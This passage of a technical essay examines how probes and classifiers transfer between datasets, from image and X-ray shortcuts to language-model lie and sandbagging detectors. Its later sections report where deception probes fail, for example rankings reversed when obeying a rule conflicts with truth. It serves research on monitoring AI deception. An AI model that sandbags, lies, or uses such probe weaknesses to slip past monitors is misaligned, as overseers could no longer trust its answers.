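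The text baseline scores as well on the user's turns alone as on the full conversation, so the cues are in what the simulated user writes. The probes do no better than this baseline. The conversations were meant to reveal the attribute, which left the probes almost nothing to add, so this result doesn't show that the model lacks an internal representation of its user.

Garg attributes part of the loss between the two sources to the writing style of the model that produced the text. For gender, the scores suggest that nearly all of the loss comes from a harder test set. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scores 0.95 on others from the same source and 0.76 on Llama-2-Chat's, but even one trained on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scores only 0.77 on others from that source. For socioeconomic status, the gap of 0.07 between the last two columns fits Garg's explanation better.

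### From the floor to the ceiling

The upper reference is the ceiling, the best score that all the information in the test inputs allows. Garg combines the two references in one formula:

normalised score = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The denominator is the headroom, which is the ceiling minus the surface baseline. A normalised score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it reaches the ceiling, the best score the inputs allow. For the translations, with a ceiling of 1, the score is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. The recovered-accuracy measure in mishajw's forum study gives credit for guessing, and subtracting the baseline removes that credit.

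Garg tested the formula on small neural networks that estimate an effect from 32 simulated studies. Each study has an estimate and a sampling variance, which measures the estimate's random error. The true effect also varies between studies by a hidden amount, which a network can estimate only from the scatter of the estimates. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both sources of variation. The floor is the score of the best prediction from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling is the score of the best prediction from the variances and estimates together. Because Garg designed the simulation, both scores can be computed by numerical integration.

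Garg then changed the data so that sampling error replaced the hidden variation as the main source of scatter. The scores are R², the share of variation in the target that a prediction explains.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Normalised score | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of the available information as before. Its raw score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling fell by an even larger proportion because random error now obscures most of the information in the scatter. The lower raw score is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the shifted data badly.

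The network's own predictions are harder to judge. In the largest network, their error rose twelvefold, and went from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of a method that knows the hidden variation. No method without that knowledge could match it on the shifted data, so we can't tell how much of the increase in error a better network would have avoided.

The share also depends on how the researcher defines the ceiling. When Garg used only linear methods for the floor, probe and ceiling, the normalised score was about 0.95 on both the original and the shifted data, because a linear method extracts much less from the full inputs than the best possible method. With a linear probe, researchers can use a linear ceiling to measure how easily simple methods can read the information from the model, or the exact ceiling to measure how much information the probe misses in total.

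Very different raw scores can also correspond to similar shares of the headroom. Probes of scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, had an R² of 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. They recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom, respectively.

### When the normalised score misleads

Garg doesn't apply the formula when the floor is well below chance. In the transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than", the floor is 0 and the 70B probe's accuracy is 0.55. With a ceiling of 1, the probe would appear to recover 55% of the headroom, although it does little better than guessing. Comparing the raw accuracy with both chance and the floor is clearer.

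The formula is also unstable when there is very little headroom between floor and ceiling. For the user attributes, the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08 because wording predicts them so well. The education probe scores −0.24 for being about one percentage point below its floor, and the gender probe scores 0.27 for being about two points above its floor. Small errors in any of the three inputs could reverse such results.

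In the invented datasets from the two-feature example, the normalised score ranks a classifier that relies mostly on statement length above one that uses only the concept. From A to B, the first classifier has an AUROC of 0.987, which equals the ceiling. A baseline that uses only length reaches 0.983, so the headroom is 0.004, and the classifier recovers all of it for a normalised score of 1. From C to A, the concept classifier scores 0.760. Length is uninformative in C, so the length baseline scores 0.5 and the normalised score is 0.53. Printing the floor beside the raw score would make the problem obvious.

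For real datasets, the ceiling is usually an estimate. An estimate that is too low inflates the normalised score, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for the truth probes, which can only lower a positive score. The self score M(j, j) is a more realistic upper reference in a transfer matrix, but it underestimates the ceiling if the classifier is weak or has little training data. It can also overestimate the ceiling by including the benefit of a shortcut, as dataset A's self score does in the two-feature example.

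### Subtracting the model's own confidence

A different lower reference changed the interpretation of a ten-by-ten matrix in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024). The paper describes probes trained to predict whether a language model's own answer was correct, using datasets on general knowledge, mathematics, film reviews, inference between sentences and common-sense reasoning. The probes read the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

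Orgad and colleagues recorded the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so no cell in the raw matrix could fall below 0.5. The fact that most cells were above 0.5 is therefore not by itself evidence of a general truth signal. A reversed ranking with an AUROC of 0.10 appears as 0.90, and random departures from 0.5 in either direction look like transfer. They also chose the layer and token for each column by what worked best on the test dataset, which gives the transferred probes another advantage.

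They then subtracted the score of a simple baseline that uses the model's output. Before choosing a token, a language model assigns each candidate a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The baseline measures confidence by the lowest logit among the answer tokens. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scores 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.71 on mathematics and 0.53 on Winobias, a test of gender bias. Probes trained on those datasets score 0.85, 0.92 and 0.92, respectively.

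After the subtraction, transferred probes rarely had an advantage. The exceptions were mostly transfers between datasets that require similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that language models have several skill-specific signals of truth instead of a universal one, and that earlier evidence of transfer may have been overstated.

Whether it is fair to subtract the logits' score from the probe's score depends on what the probe is for. A developer who wants to catch wrong answers gains little from a probe that performs no better than the logits, which are already available. But when researchers are testing what the model represents, the subtraction can hide what they are looking for. The model computes its logits from its activations. If it had a general representation of whether an answer is correct, and this representation also determined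 its confidence, a perfect probe and the logits would score the same, and the difference would be zero.

The wording floor doesn't have this problem, because it contains none of the model's knowledge. We can use it to check whether the text alone could explain the transfer, and use the logit baseline to check whether the probe adds anything to the confidence already visible in the model's logits.

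Combining the two scores is more informative than subtracting one from the other. Suppose the probe and the logits each have an AUROC of 0.76, so the difference is zero. If they rank the answers identically, using both still gives 0.76. If they carry independent information, and both scores are normally distributed with equal spread in each class, the best combination gives 0.84. *How High Is 0.6?* discusses conditional probing, a general version of this approach that measures how much a score improves when the classifier receives the activations in addition to the baseline's features.

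Orgad and colleagues also found some evidence that a probe and the model's behaviour can disagree. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points, with the largest gains where the model showed no preference for the right answer. So the activations contained information that the most frequent answer didn't reveal. But the probes were trained on the same task, so the result doesn't show that this information transfers to other tasks.

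### Dividing a loss between inputs and labels

A floor and a ceiling show how good a transfer score is, but not why it is lower than the self score. Cai and colleagues use a three-part formula to explain the gap. To find the inputs that two datasets share, they train a classifier to predict which dataset an example came from, then give the most weight to examples that it can't confidently assign to either.

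The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of their models lost. DANN is a training method designed to make a network's features look the same in the training and test data.

| Training → test data | Shared inputs are harder | Labels relate differently to inputs | Inputs are rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia → Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, age 25 or under → all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
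| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

About three quarters of the loss in Maryland comes from a changed relation between inputs and labels, with a standard error of about one point. Cai and colleagues had created this change by leaving education, which tends to be higher in Maryland, out of the data. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia's data, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. The change came from a missing variable rather than label disagreement, since "employed" meant the same thing in both states.

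The model trained on young people needed a different remedy. Its training data included no older adults, and training on people of all ages raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%.

The split also depends on how the inputs are represented. For the satellite models, Cai and colleagues compared the networks' internal features instead of the raw images. DANN reduced the losses from changed inputs, as intended, but the same features now predicted different labels in the two datasets, so the total loss fell only from 7.4 points to 7.0. A split based on a probe's activations could similarly depend on the choice of layer.

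The method works for one pair of datasets at a time and only for losses that average over individual examples. AUROC compares pairs of examples instead, so researchers with a matrix of AUROCs would first have to calculate accuracy or another suitable metric for the cells they want to explain. Before running the subgroup search in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, an expert has to specify the smallest group and the smallest change worth investigating.

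### When a new test set is harder than intended

Models can lose accuracy even on a test set built to copy an existing one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes three new test sets for ImageNet. Accuracy fell on the set meant to match the original most closely, but not on all three. For each new set, models' accuracy was roughly linearly related to their accuracy on the original.

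The way the researchers selected images is part of the explanation. They measured each image's selection frequency, the share of human raters who agreed that it showed the intended category. Classifiers did much better on images with high selection frequencies, in both the original test set and the new ones. For one of the new sets, they tried to match the original's selection frequencies so that the images would be equally clear.

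Matching a new test set to an original one is difficult when only a few people rate each image. In an invented example, the original test set is 80% clear images and 20% ambiguous ones, while the pool of new candidates is 40% clear and 60% ambiguous. A rater accepts a clear image with probability 0.9 and an ambiguous one with probability 0.6. For both collections, researchers ask five raters about each image and keep only the images that all five accept.

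The measured selection frequency is now 100% in both sets. But some ambiguous images were accepted by luck, and the new pool had more ambiguous images to begin with. About 97% of the selected original images are clear, compared with 84% of the new ones. A classifier that is right on 80% of clear images and 40% of ambiguous ones in both sets scores 78.7% on the original selection and 73.4% on the new one, a drop of 5.3 points due entirely to the larger share of ambiguous images.

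*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, a 2020 reanalysis by Engstrom and colleagues, argues that this kind of error accounts for much of the accuracy drop on the frequency-matched test set. New ratings can reveal the mismatch. In the invented example, a fresh group of raters would accept 89% of the selected original images but only 85% of the new ones.

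## Experiments that plant, remove or cancel a cue

Collecting a new test set changes many things at once, even when researchers try to copy an old one. In an experiment, researchers can instead change the suspected cue in a fixed set of examples while keeping the concept the same. If the classifier's scores then change, the cue is responsible, as long as the edit altered nothing else that matters.

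A matrix of datasets A and B in the two-feature example doesn't reveal the length cue. But suppose we change one statement's style value from 1.5 to −1.5 and keep its concept value fixed. The log-odds from A's classifier, x_c + 3x_s, fall by 9, which divides the odds by about 8,000. The output of C's classifier doesn't change. This test needs no label for the statement and no third dataset that happens to lack the cue.

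Researchers can also change the cue in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did when they varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

### Planting a cue in photographs

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, planted cues in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained networks on each of the 45 pairs of categories and added a cue to 30% of the training images in each class. The first cue was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The second was a faint pattern of noise, different for each class, that people can hardly see.

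They then made three versions of the same test photographs. In the congruent version, every image carried the cue paired with its class in training. In the incongruent version, every image carried the other class's cue. The neutral version had no cue.

Datasets A, D and C in the two-feature example correspond to these three versions. The incongruent version is especially useful when a classifier has learned both the cue and the concept, because such a classifier could do well on neutral images and still follow the cue when the two conflict. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 70% of the training images had no cue, so the networks also had to learn something about the objects. After ordinary training, their accuracy was very high on the congruent images and low on the incongruent ones.

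Dagaev and colleagues give exact figures for a simpler experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a linear classifier and a deep network on plain and coloured digits. In the coloured set, each digit had its own colour, with slight random variation. The cells are accuracies averaged over ten runs, and guessing would give 0.10.

| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on plain digits | Tested on coloured digits |
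|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Plain | 0.908 | 0.899 |
| Linear | Coloured | 0.617 | 0.970 |
| Deep | Plain | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| Deep | Coloured | 0.384 | 0.999 |

The deep network trained on coloured digits loses most of its accuracy when the colour is removed. The same network reaches 0.996 when trained on plain digits, so they aren't too hard for it. Only colour differs between the two datasets, so removing it caused the loss. Transfer is asymmetric, as it is between A and C, because a network that learned shape still works when colour is added, but one that learned colour doesn't work without it.

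Dagaev and colleagues suggest that a dataset may contain a shortcut if the simple classifier does nearly as well as a deep network, because the simple one should be able to learn only superficial rules. The idea resembles the wording floor, except that the baseline has limited capacity instead of limited features. The two classifiers differ by 0.029 on the coloured digits, but by only 0.088 on plain digits, so the warning does not distinguish the two datasets very well.

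The contrast is clearer on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. When Dagaev and colleagues gave each category its own texture, a very small network reached 0.701 on the textured images, compared with 0.085 when they trained and tested it on the originals. But the comparison works only if the concept remains visible, and the textures probably hid the objects. A deeper network trained on the original images fell from 0.414 on those images to 0.022 on the textured ones.

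In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) used a planted cue to compare types of network on four datasets of digits, clothing and photographs. They put a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in each training image, at a position that depended on the class, and tested the networks with and without the squares. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the squares and much lower without them. The drop was largest for vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, and smallest for convolutional networks, which detect local patterns. Longer training and higher learning rates made the drop larger.

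The square revealed the class of every training image, so the networks could fit the training data without learning anything about the objects. Interpreting the ranking of the three types also requires each type's accuracy after training on clean images, because a network that is poor at recognising photographs will lose more accuracy when the squares disappear, whatever its preference for shortcuts. Suhail and Sethi also did not test the networks with squares in the wrong positions, so their results don't show which networks would follow the square when it conflicts with the object.

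Neither study measures how often a transfer matrix would reveal a planted cue. Researchers could measure this by planting a cue in some of a matrix's datasets, varying its strength and the number of datasets that share it, and using a fixed rule to decide which datasets contain a shortcut. To count false alarms, they would also need groups of datasets that differ in difficulty or content but have no planted cue. By the two-feature formula, a length cue in only one of five datasets would show up as a row of weak transfer scores, but a cue shared by all five would not show up.

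### Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray

Real datasets often contain a suspected cue already, so researchers can try removing it. DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays, but a pacemaker or a chest drain is much harder to erase convincingly. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) presents FastDiME, which automates the editing.

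FastDiME can remove a pacemaker from an X-ray or add one, using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. To remove a pacemaker, it adds some noise to the X-ray and then removes the noise, while a separate classifier trained to recognise pacemakers steers each step towards an image without one. A penalty keeps the result close to the original, and in the later steps a mask restores the parts of the image that have hardly changed. Researchers then compare the diagnostic classifier's predictions for the original and edited images, which they can do without knowing the diagnosis.

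To check the method, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positives had the cue. At 50%, the cue carries no information about the label. The table shows the average absolute change in the predicted probability when FastDiME adds or removes the cue.

| Label and cue | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
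| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The changes grow with the strength of the correlation in all four cases, as expected. But they aren't zero at 50%, where a classifier gains nothing from using the cue. For the pacemaker classifier trained at 100%, removing a pacemaker lowers the prediction by 0.40 on average, and adding one raises it by 0.26. At 50%, both averages are within 0.02 of zero, although individual predictions still move by 0.12. Most of that movement has no consistent direction, so it may come from other changes that FastDiME makes to the image.

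The signed average change is therefore the better measure for a weak cue. At 75%, the average absolute change is 0.15, hardly more than the 0.12 on balanced data. But removing a pacemaker lowers the prediction by 0.14 on average, which is clearly different from the signed average on balanced data.

The pacemaker classifier trained at 100% had an AUROC of 0.98 on data like its training data but only 0.58 on balanced data. Weng and colleagues point out that such a drop can't show which cue the classifier used. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have text markers, either could be the shortcut. Removing only the pacemaker distinguishes between the two.

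The editing model can learn a shortcut of its own. If most training images with pacemakers also show enlarged hearts, the model may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker, changing the concept as well as the cue. Weng and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by training the steering classifier only on images of diseased patients, but found that some edits still changed more than the intended cue.

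Editing images can also expose a shortcut that transfers well between datasets. If a classifier relies on chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung, removing the drain from an image will change its prediction.

### A fixed template for deceptive replies

Text is harder to edit this way because its format, length and content tend to change together. An independent researcher had found reversed rankings in five small models when transferring from role-play to sandbagging. In September 2026, the researcher tested whether the format of the replies caused the reversal.

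The researcher replaced each of 912 sandbagging replies with "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option the reply had chosen. A Llama-3.2-3B probe trained on role-play then scored both versions, using activations averaged over the whole reply. A second probe, also trained on role-play, used only the last four tokens.

| Activations averaged over | Original reply | Fixed template | Change in AUROC |
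|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The template raises one score and lowers the other, and the two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The researcher chose the analysis before running it on this model. Correcting an error in how the code divided some of the training dialogues lowered the difference only to 0.395.

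A transfer result between these datasets therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which tokens the probe used. But the experiment doesn't show that format caused the original reversal. The template removes the reasoning that determined whether a reply counted as deceptive, so a sentence labeled "deceptive" may no longer contain anything deceptive. It also shortens the reply and puts the answer in a fixed position. Deleting only the tags that marked the parts of a reply is a cleaner change of format, but it didn't meaningfully improve whole-reply transfer in earlier tests on two other models. Both probes also score below 0.5 on the template replies, so neither ranks them usefully.

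The edits don't remove another cue, the collection each question came from, which alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Only 21 of the deceptive replies answer questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and only 29 of the honest ones answer questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A probe that responds to hazardous topics would therefore separate the two classes very well, or rank them almost completely backwards if its sign were reversed. The template's opposite effects also appeared within each collection, but the groups of 21 and 29 replies are too small to rule this explanation out. Getting both an honest and a deliberately wrong answer to every question would remove the cue.

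### Lies told in character

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests several cues separately, making each one conflict with truth. Three language models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The false answers count as lies because the model answers correctly when it isn't playing a character. Ying and colleagues used the opposite convention in their expectation-inverted data, so a probe that tracks only literal truth could not do well on both datasets.

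In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. Every false answer therefore follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, both answers follow the character prompt, which removes the prompt cue. Two other cues now favour the false answer, because the true answer is an unlikely reply and disobeys the instruction to play the character.

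Three further tests each set one cue against truth:

- **Likelihood:** a game that awards points for wrong answers makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Character's belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to agree or disagree with her.
- **Obedience:** the wrong answer to a sum follows a rule about which brackets to use, and the right answer breaks it. The rule asks for square brackets in some examples and round ones in others, so the type of bracket alone reveals nothing.

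The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes, described by their training data, and for the study's new probe.

| Training data | Own prompt | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
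| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five earlier probes score well in the first column, but two fall below chance when both answers follow the same character prompt. A further test checked whether probes fail whenever an answer follows a prompt that didn't produce it. It placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the true answer is both the more likely one and the one that obeys the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 there, compared with 0.328 after the character prompt. Moving the answers can't explain that difference, because both tests use the same true and false answers and only the prompt differs.

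Obeying the rule about brackets reverses all five rankings. Only one of the study's earlier probes scored above 0.5 on this test, and it ranked the answers completely backwards on the test of the character's belief. The low scores show that these probes respond more to rule-breaking than to truth when the two conflict. Testing the probes on the same sums without the rule would show how well each one detects wrong answers when no other cue competes.

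The new probe uses the same training data as the first probe in the table, plus questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer. The data include both the right and the wrong answer to each question, labelled by the facts, so the obedient answer is labelled false in the added part. Pooling A and D cancelled the length cue in a similar way in the two-feature example. The score with a shared character prompt rises from 0.885 to 0.976, and the obedience score rises from 0.105 to 1.000. The added questions are about chemical symbols, but a version that used only the original topics did equally well, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the conflict between obedience and truth rather than from the extra subject matter.

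The researchers designed the new training data to remove these cues, so they don't find the perfect scores on the last three tests surprising. The character test is more independent, and its results vary more. With a shared character prompt, the new probe scores 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.934 for the probe trained on replies to the same prompt. For one character, a wizard from the Harry Potter books, the new probe scores only 0.693.

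Passing the three cue tests doesn't guarantee success either. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scores at least 0.990 on all three but 0.171 with a shared character prompt. Some other, unidentified cue probably reverses its ranking.

### Training a classifier to ignore the cue

Opposing a cue in the training data requires knowing what the cue is, but other methods try to improve transfer without that knowledge. Fomin's seven corrections for prompt classifiers barely helped, though some methods have done better elsewhere. If labels from the test dataset were used to choose any part of such a method, its results show that better transfer is possible, but the method can't be applied to an unlabelled dataset.

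Dagaev and colleagues use a very small network to weight the images on which a large network trains. If the small network gives an image's correct label probability p, the image gets a weight of 1 − p. An image with p = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, a tenth of the weight of one with p = 0.5. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, these weights distinguished images with the planted cue from those without it about 91% of the time. Image weights from a large network did so only 70% of the time, the same as calling every image cue-free. The large network trained with the small network's image weights had similarly high accuracy on congruent, neutral and incongruent images.

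The weights come only from the training data. Choosing the small network is harder, because a network with too much capacity also learns real differences between the classes, and the weights then suppress useful images. This probably explains why the method helped less with easy pairs such as frogs and ships.

### Separating shared weights from dataset weights

Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, developed a method in 2012 for learning from several datasets at once. It gives all the datasets a shared set of weights, w, and adds a bias vector, Δ_i, for each dataset i. Training minimises

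½‖w‖² + (λ/2)·Σ‖Δ_i‖² + C₁·(loss of w on all datasets) + C₂·(loss of w + Δ_i on each dataset i)

The third term trains the shared weights, w, to classify well on their own, and the last term allows them to be adjusted for each dataset. If λ is very large, the bias vectors shrink to zero, leaving an ordinary classifier trained on the pooled data. If λ is zero, the weights for different datasets are not tied to each other. For a new dataset, researchers discard the bias vectors and use only w.

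Khosla and colleagues tested this on four photograph collections and five kinds of object, holding out each collection in turn for testing. Average precision was 2.8 points higher for classification and 0.7 points higher for detection than with an ordinary classifier trained on the same three collections. They don't explain how they set λ, C₁ and C₂, so it is unclear whether test scores influenced those values.

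The bias vectors seem to capture differences between the collections. Khosla and colleagues used them to pick out each collection's photographs of cars and people from a mixture, although they had not trained the vectors for that. In seven of eight cases, a collection's own vector did this better than the other three. The exception was SUN09's photographs of people, which LabelMe's vector identified slightly better.

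The method can separate only cues that differ between the training datasets. If we applied it to equal amounts of data from A and D, the two bias vectors could absorb the opposite length cues and leave the concept in the shared weights. If we applied it to A and B, which have the same length cue, that cue would remain in the shared weights.

### Joint training and the model's own confidence

*The Confidence Manifold* reports a much larger improvement from training on several datasets together. The first column of scores below is for probes trained only on TruthfulQA, and the second is for probes trained on three datasets that exclude the test dataset. Both columns show AUROCs averaged over three sets of science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims.

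| Language model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |

The GPT-2 models hardly benefit. They are smaller than the others and weren't trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and instruction training.

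Fitting these probes used no labels from the left-out dataset, but the gain may not come from the variety of the training datasets. TruthfulQA contains tempting false answers, so it may be a poor training source for probes tested on ordinary questions. A probe trained on the science questions alone might transfer well to the common-sense questions. Scores for probes trained on each dataset alone would show how much joint training improves on the best of them.

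The averages also leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, because its examples have a different structure. Probes trained on TruthfulQA ranked HaluEval's examples in reverse, scoring between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Leaving HaluEval out makes the average transfer from TruthfulQA look better than it was.

A shared cue, the model's confidence, could also explain some of the restored transfer. When the researchers asked Qwen2-7B to judge whether answers were true, its stated probabilities gave AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.95 on the same three test sets, higher than the jointly trained probe's average of 0.905. A probe that detected only the model's confidence could therefore match the joint probe. The same method scored only 0.48 on TruthfulQA, where confidence is a poor guide to truth. Training the joint probe on the other three datasets and testing it on TruthfulQA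 would better show whether it detects more than confidence.

### Choosing components with and without labels

The best results in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* used labels from the test dataset. Yoo and Skapars started with no components, repeatedly added the one that most improved the score on labelled test-domain examples, and stopped when no addition gained more than 0.001. They measured the final score on examples not used in the selection. For reports that conceal insider trading, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929.

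Using fewer components doesn't fully explain the gain, because probes limited to the same number of components, chosen for having the most variation, did much worse on both insider trading reports and sandbagging. Choosing the components that mattered most to a probe trained on the test domain was also unreliable, and scored below chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the classes in both domains but in opposite directions, in which case a weight learned from role-play would make the transferred probe worse.

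Holding out examples protects against selecting components by luck, but not against selecting them for a cue that appears throughout the test dataset. The sandbagging replies come from the same source as those in the template experiment, where the question's origin nearly determined the label. The search could therefore have found components that distinguish hazardous questions from ordinary ones. Its success shows that a probe trained on role-play can separate the sandbagging replies, but not that it does so by detecting deception.

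In the version without test labels, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight source examples with the highest and the lowest values for each component, and asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how well the contrast would generalise. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. A probe using the other 81 components did worse on all three test sets, which suggests that the ratings were informative. Yoo and Skapars took the layer from earlier work, where it had given the best transfer between datasets, so even this version depended partly on labelled transfer results.

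### Persona coordinates

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose the components before looking at any of the evaluation datasets. They asked Llama-3.2-3B to answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, as seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and as its default assistant. Averaging the activations for each character gives 16 points, and the directions along which these points vary most serve as coordinates. They then trained an ordinary linear probe on the position of each example in a deception dataset along the first three directions. They built similar coordinates for sycophancy.

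In transfer matrices for five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, persona coordinates mostly improved transfer between datasets where it had been weak, while some probes scored lower on the dataset they were trained on, as we would expect if the projection removed cues specific to each dataset. The raw sycophancy probes formed two blocks, with good transfer within each block but poor transfer between them, and the coordinates improved transfer between the blocks.

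The evaluation labels may have influenced how many coordinates to use, though they did not determine the coordinates themselves. The text describes probes with three components, but the plotted improvements are labelled PC1 for deception and PC3 for sycophancy. If the researchers chose these settings after comparing transfer scores, the gains are somewhat too high. The sycophancy test sets also have only 22 to 40 examples each. At an AUROC of 0.7, a balanced set of 40 gives a standard error of about 0.08, so differences between individual cells are unreliable.

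Better transfer could also come from a cue that the characters share with the datasets. Three of the deception datasets involve role-play, a conversational game or instructions to deceive, so a direction that separates playing a shady character from being a helpful assistant might work on all three. Testing these probes on true and false answers given under the same character prompt would show whether they detect the lie or only the character.
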